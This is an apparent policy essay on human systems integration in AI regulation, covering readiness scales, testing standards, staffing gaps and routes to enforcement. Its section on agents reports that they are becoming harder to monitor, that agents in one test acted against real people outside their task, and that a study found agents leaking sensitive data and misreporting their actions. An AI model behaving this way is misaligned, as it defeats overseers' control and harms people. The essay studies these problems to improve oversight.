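The two scales are designed to move together. HFES's 2021 draft of the standard, *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process*, includes a matrix that rates the risk to a programme when human readiness falls behind. A lag of one level is a moderate risk early in development, but a high risk from technology level 7 onwards, because design changes have become expensive by then. If the dose software already works reliably elsewhere (technology level 9) but has reached only human level 6, the matrix rates the risk as very high. Developers should start bringing in more representative users by level 5 at the latest.

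A rating summarises evidence that somebody else has to produce. The draft leaves out any detailed process for assessing a system and relies on qualified specialists to judge whether it has reached a level. *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* (Handley, 2025) confirms that the standard does not identify a process for generating the data. Handley helped to set up the group that wrote the standard, so this is unlikely to be a hostile reading. Without a set process, two hospitals could both claim level 7 even if one had tested 59 doctors and the other only five.

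An update to an AI system can invalidate its rating. A system at level 9 that starts making unfamiliar errors has arguably dropped back to level 6 or 7 until someone tests it again. In *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, Yalim and Handley (2025) apply the scale to such systems and report that the US defence department was adopting the standard. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering already encourages programmes to raise human and technology readiness together.

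### The proposed HFES standard on testing

HFES has also proposed a standard, Human-AI Systems Test and Evaluation (HAISTE), that would come much closer to describing an actual test. According to HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025), testers would have to consider whether people can use the AI to achieve their goals, whether they notice and react properly when it is wrong, and whether its presence changes their performance in unintended ways. The dose test covers all three. The standard would include scenarios, test environments, methods, metrics and training, arranged along the Human Readiness Levels.

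The scope covers high-risk and low-risk uses, at work and elsewhere, and people affected by fully autonomous systems as well as people who operate them. HFES excludes tests of the AI alone, software security, privacy, legal compliance and wider ethical questions such as effects on employment. These exclusions keep the project manageable, but a hospital would still need the supplier's figures for the software alone, and meeting the standard wouldn't by itself show compliance with Article 14.

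A working group formed in October 2024, with 12 members from the defence department, industry and academia, has been preparing an outline of HAISTE. HFES invited interested parties to sign up for the consultation by September 2025. In 2026, HFES still listed HAISTE as a proposed standard, with no draft to download. It plans to issue the document as guidance for industry.

### Pentagon guidance

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published guidance in 2024 with 13 concepts for testing how people and AI work together. The list helps a test team notice what it has forgotten, but the team still has to choose the tasks, measures and acceptable results for its own system.

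A bigger weakness of CDAO's supplementary guidance is that programmes may not use it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the rules for the Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway cover AI testing explicitly only when read together with this guidance, which deals with AI-specific metrics and the conditions in which a system will operate. The pathway's core testing guidance doesn't fully include this material, so a programme manager in a hurry could follow the core guidance and never open the supplement. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds further non-binding guidance on testing during development.

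### NIST's draft framework

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which NIST released as a draft in August 2026, is a more general method for building an evaluation. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it meets the needs of its intended use. The supplier can verify the dose software by itself, but validating it requires knowledge of the hospital.

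*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) describes the framework's four stages. An organisation decides what it wants to know ("articulate and organize"), works out what to measure and how ("define and construct"), runs the evaluation ("apply and measure"), and then asks what the results mean ("synthesize and interrogate"). The assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the things the organisation wants to measure. For example, a hospital might treat a simulated night shift as an event and measure the detection of dangerous doses.

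NIST deliberately provides no standard list of tests that every system must pass. This is sensible for a framework meant to cover everything from statistical models to AI agents, but it lets an organisation choose a question that is too easy. A hospital could choose to measure the software's accuracy, carry out all four stages properly, and never involve a doctor. NIST has tried out methods that do involve people. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. It combined tests of the models, deliberate attempts to make them fail, field tests, and questionnaires for the testers. Its scenarios, such as planning meals and avoiding television spoilers, were very different from work on a hospital ward at night.

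Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026. Marks, a risk consultant, highlights its warning about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. This could happen to tests with seeded errors. If every test of the dose software included a patient with failing kidneys, hospitals would soon train their doctors to check the kidneys, and detection rates would rise without doctors getting any better at catching other mistakes. A regulator that relied on such tests would need a large stock of errors, most of them secret, and would have to add new ones as the software changed.

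## What existing rules leave out and how human systems integration could be required

General AI rules leave much of human systems integration to companies' discretion, and a good test protects people only if someone is required to run it. The table compares four instruments on the seven domains and on four matters that cut across them. "Required" marks a binding duty and "advised" a voluntary one. The EU duties shown apply to high-risk systems from December 2027. The entries for the draft European standard on human oversight are based on its headings.

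| | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 | NIST framework | Draft European standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manpower | Absent, except for biometric identification | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Personnel | Required | Absent | Advised | Advised for biometric identification |
| Training | Required | Required | Advised | Advised |
| Human factors engineering | Required | Required | Advised | Advised |
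| Safety and occupational health | Required | Required | Advised | Advised |
| Force protection and survivability | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Habitability | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Workload | Absent | Absent | Absent | Advised |
| Loss of skill | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Retraining after updates | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Trade-offs between domains | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

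Some of these entries are generous. The safety row mostly concerns harm to patients, applicants and the public rather than staff exhaustion. Several instruments have rules on cybersecurity or fail-safes, but these protect the software and don't ensure that a ward can work without it.

The biggest gap is staffing. Except for biometric identification, no instrument in the table requires anyone to work out how many people oversight needs. A hospital could train every nurse, install a well-designed alert and still leave one doctor with more calls than they can handle in a shift. None of the instruments requires staff to practise without the system, or to be retrained when an update changes how it fails.

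The lack of a requirement to weigh trade-offs makes the other gaps harder to close. If alerts increase after an update, the hospital can raise the alert threshold, hire another nurse or retrain everyone, and these options differ in cost and risk. Unless it has to compare them, the hospital will probably choose the cheapest option already in its paperwork, which is usually more training.

### AI agents and general-purpose models

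Most of these rules suit a system that produces one output at a time, such as a risk score. An AI agent that takes an action every ten seconds for eight hours would take 2,880 actions, and a reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each would need 16 hours. If software selected 5% of the actions for review, the reviewer would need only 48 minutes but would depend on the software to select the right ones.

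Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this problem. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate classifier that automatically blocks risky actions stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

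The testers refused only six commands that the automated check let through, so using them as a second check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells the product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so it can't show how much useful work the check blocks. But the company's data from real use also favor the automated check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, which may explain part of that difference.

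The same data suggest that people would be more useful reviewing an agent's plans than its individual commands. Users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are at least reading them. A function allocation for agents might therefore have people approve plans and set limits while software checks individual steps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

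That arrangement relies on the automated monitor, and recent evidence suggests that AI agents are becoming harder to monitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) explains that developers typically use one AI agent to watch another by reading its actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing that reasoning down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the underlying paper, concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

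Expert organisations can get this wrong too. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests. According to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened internet access, added live monitoring, and reassessed how it designs tests. None of the instruments in the table specifies how many people such monitoring needs or how quickly they must be able to stop an agent.

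General-purpose models raise a different difficulty because nobody knows at release who will use them or for what. Whoever chooses the task therefore has to do the task analysis. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general model can study recruiters and test how they use the tool, if the model's developer discloses how the model tends to fail and gives notice of updates. The gap is widest where nobody builds a product. A retailer whose recruiters paste CVs into a chatbot may have become the provider of a high-risk system without any analysis of the task, using a chatbot whose supplier didn't expect that use.

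### Seven ways to require the work

Governments, buyers and insurers could close these gaps in several ways, only some of which affect how many people the deployer puts on a shift.

| Route | Who enforces it | Who pays first | Effect on the deployer's staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan required by law | A regulator | Provider and deployer | Direct, if the law binds deployers |
| Clause in a harmonised standard | Authorities that enforce the AI Act | Provider | Only through the provider's instructions |
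| Test before approval | The authority that approves the product | Provider | Direct, if approval sets a minimum crew |
| Procurement condition | The buyer | Buyer, through the price | Direct, in the buyer's own organisation |
| Developer liability | Courts | Whoever is liable | Indirect, if deployers share liability |
| Incident reporting | A regulator or reporting body | Those who file and analyse reports | Reveals shortages but doesn't fix them |
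| Insurance and certification | Insurers and certifiers | Provider or deployer | Direct, if cover depends on it |

The law could require the provider and the deployer each to write a plan stating who will use the system, how many people the job takes, how they will keep their skills, and who decides when two domains conflict. An inspector could then compare the plans with the actual rota.

American railways offer a precedent. In 2008 Congress required many of them to install positive train control, which stops a train automatically to prevent an accident, and the Federal Railroad Administration wrote detailed rules for it. *Appendix E to Part 236* of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out how designers of train control systems should allow for the abilities of the people who operate and maintain them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes related rules under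 which a company's safety plan must contain a human factors analysis. The rail rules also call for companies to document their assumptions about human performance in a form that can be compared with later experience. If Boeing had kept such a record for the 737 MAX, investigators could have checked it after the first crash.

The cost depends mostly on the number of sites. In the hospital example, the work took 30 days of a specialist's time and led to 600 hours of training. At invented rates of €800 a day and €40 an hour, that would cost €48,000. The most likely failure is a plan that nobody acts on, which happened fairly often in defence. Inspectors would need the power to order changes, and someone senior would have to approve the trade-offs.

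A clause in a harmonised standard could require human systems integration. The draft European standard already has headings on overload and reaction time. A strong clause might require the provider's instructions to state how many outputs an hour a trained reviewer can check while still catching a declared share of the errors. The quality management standard gained legal effect in October 2026, which shows that this route can work, though slowly.

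Companies would pay for the user tests behind such figures, and any delay while the committee argues about the wording would hurt the whole market. A weak clause could do real harm, because a provider that followed it would still gain the presumption of conformity.

A rule could require a performance test before approval, and its text can be very short. Crootof and colleagues point out that US regulations already require makers of certain medical devices, including chest compression machines, to show through human factors testing that the intended users can use the device effectively. The FDA's guidance supplies the detail.

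Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, proposes requiring public agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the decision is suitable for automation and that people can oversee the system in practice. Researchers would start with cheap experiments on members of the public, then test the officials who will oversee the algorithm. The agency would publish the results, and an elected body or a public consultation would decide whether to go ahead. Green borrows the approval step from places such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

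None of the 41 policies Green reviewed in 2021 required such a test of people and algorithm together. Australia's technical standard now comes close to requiring one, but Australian agencies judge their own results.

Testing 59 doctors for three hours each would cost about €14,000 for their time alone, at an illustrative rate of €80 an hour. A greater danger than the cost is that the test could be unrealistic, as Boeing's simulation was when it left out the competing alarms. An authority without human factors specialists might approve such a test.

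**Conditions in public procurement.** A public buyer can require a staffing limit, a user test or notice of updates in its contract and withhold payment if the supplier fails to deliver. HFES's *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, a 2019 policy statement, calls on all US federal departments to require human systems integration when they acquire systems, and on each agency to put a senior official in charge of it. The Navy's destroyer contracts, which capped crew size, show that suppliers respond to such conditions.

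Buyers can require human systems integration in purchase contracts without a new law, and they may recover the cost. Suppose the requirement adds €20,000 to the price of a sepsis alert system, and the resulting analysis leads the hospital to merge repeated alerts. If that saves four nursing hours a night at €40 an hour, the hospital recovers the extra cost in 125 nights. But one small hospital can't dictate terms to a large software company, and any buyer under pressure may waive the requirement to get the system sooner. Hospitals could strengthen their bargaining position by agreeing on standard clauses.

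**Developer liability.** Developers have a reason to test with users before release if courts can make them pay for harm caused by a confusing design or an unrealistic assumption about users. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. The sums can be large. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge over the 737 MAX, although the charge was for misleading the FAA rather than for bad design.

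Liability applies only after somebody has been hurt, and a patient who is treated too late may never learn that an alert went unanswered. Making the developer liable for everything would also give the hospital less reason to staff its wards. Dividing liability according to who controlled the cause would be fairer. The supplier would be liable for failing to disclose that scores are unreliable in the first hour, and the hospital for giving one doctor 13.5 hours of work in a 12-hour shift.

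**Incident reports that record human factors.** The AI Act will require reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. A useful report would also record how many alerts the person using the system had handled that shift, how long they had to respond, which software version was running, and when they last did the task unaided.

These questions matter because people rarely describe a problem in technical terms. A nurse, for example, is unlikely to write "automation bias". The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a talk on a similar problem by Erie Meyer of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Bank customers who struggled with chatbots seldom used the word "chatbot" in their complaints to the bureau. Its staff found the complaints by searching for "human", because people wrote that they couldn't reach one.

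The best-known precedent is in aviation, where pilots have sent confidential reports to a system run by NASA since 1976. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations that they report promptly. Without such protection, staff may keep quiet about their own mistakes. A report might take half an hour to write, but analysts also need time to read it. The number of reports doesn't measure how often a problem happens, because some cases may go unreported.

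**Insurance and voluntary certification.** At the same workshop, Jill Crisman of the UL Digital Safety Research Institute, part of a US safety-testing group, argued that an outside body should certify AI tools, as UL does for other products. Crisman also suggested that companies measure and insure against the harm their tools could cause. Stronger warranties might then encourage them to release new applications gradually.

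An insurer could offer a discount to suppliers that run a realistic user test. If a supplier has a 1 in 200 chance each year of facing a €2 million claim, its expected loss is €10,000 a year. A €14,000 test that led to changes halving that risk would save €5,000 a year and pay for itself in about three years. Insurers don't yet have the loss records to set such discounts with confidence, which is another argument for incident reports. Certifiers have a conflict of interest because the companies they assess pay them, and buyers can mistake a certificate of good management processes for proof that users can cope with the system.

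### The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's guardrails

In October 2023, HFES published 11 recommended guardrails for AI. The first four apply to all AI and the rest to safety-critical uses such as driving and healthcare. An inspector could enforce some of them almost as written.

| Guardrail | Specific enough to enforce? |
|---|---|
| 1. Label all AI outputs and identify their sources | Labels, yes. A language model often can't trace an answer to a source |
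| 2. Label false AI content as "fiction" or "fake", and treat violations as fraud | Partly. The rule needs to separate deception from honest error |
| 3. Expose and eliminate bias, and disclose known limits | Disclosure, yes. "Eliminate" has no agreed test |
| 4. Make developers liable for their systems' performance | Yes, once the law divides liability with deployers |
| 5. Explain outputs in a way users understand | No, without a test of understanding |
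| 6. Show users the system's confidence, mode and data quality, and share accident data with government | Partly. An inspector can check the display but not whether it helps |
| 7. Test with representative users, who must detect failures and take over in time | Nearly. It needs a sample size and a pass mark |
| 8. Alert operators in time when they must act | Only with a number of seconds, as in the rules for cars |
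| 9. Return to a safe state after a failure | Yes, where a safe state exists |
| 10. Train users, and train them again after every update | Yes, but it is too broad |
| 11. Certify autonomous systems as at least as safe as experienced, unimpaired people | Yes, once an authority chooses the measure |

The seventh guardrail is the most valuable. According to the explanation beside it, a system should be at least as safe as manual operation, both when the automation works and when it fails and a person has to take over. This supplies part of the missing pass mark. Taken literally, the second condition would rule out many useful systems, because someone who takes over during a failure will usually do worse than someone who had control all along. A regulator could instead require the system to be safer than manual operation overall, and set a separate limit on how often takeovers may fail.

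Following the tenth guardrail as worded would take a lot of staff time. If the sepsis supplier updated its software monthly and each of 150 nurses needed half an hour of training every time, the training would take 900 hours a year. HFES's explanation is more moderate because it focuses on updates that change how the AI behaves.

The fifth guardrail concerns explanations, which may not help as much as HFES hopes. HFES cites several studies in which explanations helped, but Green cites experiments in which they led people to trust wrong recommendations more. A test with seeded errors would show whether a particular product's explanations help, so the fifth guardrail would work better as part of the seventh.

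None of the guardrails requires an organisation to calculate staffing or to keep people practised at working unaided. They mostly bind developers, so they leave the largest gap in the first table open. HFES's 2019 statement on procurement does more to close it.

HFES's *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership*, written for the Trump administration in 2025, repeats the society's 11 earlier recommendations but presents them as a way to compete. It cites a McKinsey study in which companies that were good at user-centred design outperformed competitors by as much as two to one, although successful companies may simply have more money to spend on design. HFES's *FY 2026 Appropriations, New AI Action Plan, and Congressional Outlook* (2025) reports that the final plan includes some of the society's comments.

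Endsley, who chairs HFES's government relations work, wrote in Federal News Network's *The imperative of AI guardrails* that putting such guardrails into practice would require action by Congress. HFES's *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) goes much further, asking Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications, including defence, healthcare and transport, unless the system has safeguards and has passed tests. Those tests would cover whether the people who monitor the AI can understand its actions and respond to its errors.

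Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system is the right approach for a weapon or an autopilot. As a legal text, though, the proposal lacks a pass mark for the tests, an authority to judge them and a definition of "healthcare", which could include software that books appointments. HFES supports the proposal with studies of unreliable AI, including one from 2026 that found agents disclosing sensitive information and misreporting their own actions. Even if later systems make fewer such mistakes, somebody should still test them together with the people who use them, because rare errors are harder to catch.

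### Objections and replies

**Small firms may not be able to afford required user testing.** If a user test costs €60,000, a supplier with 500 customers can recover the cost by charging each €120, but one with ten customers has to charge each €6,000. A strict rule could therefore leave the market to large companies, whose products may be no better. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that their rail, nuclear and medical examples come from fields where failures can kill people, and that such heavy regulation may be less justified elsewhere.

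Regulators can reduce the burden by requiring full tests only where a missed error could cause serious harm. They could also maintain shared sets of test cases, or let several small suppliers of similar tools test together in one simulated ward. Some cost would remain, but exempting a supplier that can't afford to test whether nurses notice a fatal error would only pass the risk to patients.

People worry that detailed rules will make designs hard to change. The rail rules, for example, limit displays to seven colours and require non-urgent information to appear in the lower right-hand corner. This may be sensible in a train cab, but it would be useless for a voice assistant, and changing a regulation can take years.

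Crootof and colleagues describe two less rigid models. Nuclear regulations state a general principle and leave the detail to guidance, which the regulator can revise more easily. The FDA's guidance is even more general because medical devices have such varied users and settings. Most AI products do too, so lawmakers should generally prescribe the test and let companies choose the design. A few fixed features, such as a working stop control, are still worth requiring because the requirement is unlikely to prove a mistake.

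**Oversight duties put the blame on operators.** The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator of a failing automated system a "moral crumple zone". In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's designers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Crootof and colleagues cite the 2017 collision between the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain and another ship, in which ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain switched to manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and allowed sailors to transfer steering between stations without realising it. An inquiry that blamed only "human error" would have missed the role of the system's design. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a theoretical paper, likewise finds that failures in human-in-the-loop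 arrangements are often outside the human's control.

Human systems integration answers much of this objection because it puts the duties on people with more power. If a hospital has signed a plan that gives each nurse 12 minutes per alert, it can't easily blame a nurse who had only three minutes. A law could go further and bar providers and employers from using an operator's mistake as a defence unless they can show that a typical trained person could have done the task in the time available.

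**Oversight lends legitimacy to bad systems.** Green also argues that promising human review makes it easier for officials to adopt an algorithm they should have rejected. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", but had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

A short calculation supports Green on this point. Of 100 matches, 96 would be wrong. A reviewer who caught 90% of the wrong matches and accepted all four correct ones would still pass on about ten wrong ones, so roughly 70% of the matches that officers acted on would be mistaken. No realistic training or staffing plan would make these matches a sound basis for an arrest.

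A human systems integration programme could expose such a system if somebody had the authority to cancel it. But Green also argues that some uses, including facial recognition by police, would be unjust even if they were accurate and well supervised, and that better oversight would only make them harder to oppose. Human factors evidence can't settle whether a use is unjust, so legislators have to decide separately which uses to ban, and should do so before anyone designs the reviewer's interface.

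One objection is that more automation would be safer than more supervision. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers respond to AI by requiring a human in the loop, given the evidence that automation works well in fields such as healthcare and transport. The evidence on supervision supports this objection. On average, people working with AI do worse than whichever of the two does better alone, and Anthropic's testers added almost nothing to the automated check.

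In human systems integration, function allocation can assign a task entirely to the machine, so a person doesn't have to approve every output. Nuclear designers already automate responses that must happen faster than operators can act. A good rule would therefore let a provider remove human approval if realistic tests show that the system does better without it, considering both the number of errors and the harm they cause. The eleventh guardrail describes roughly this standard for autonomous systems.

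Even without a reviewer, people still have to decide what the system may do, notice when conditions change, investigate incidents and take over during an outage. These jobs need staff, training and time, and they become harder if monitoring tools become less able to track what agents are doing. A company that cites its automated monitor to justify employing fewer people should have to retest that monitor with each new model.
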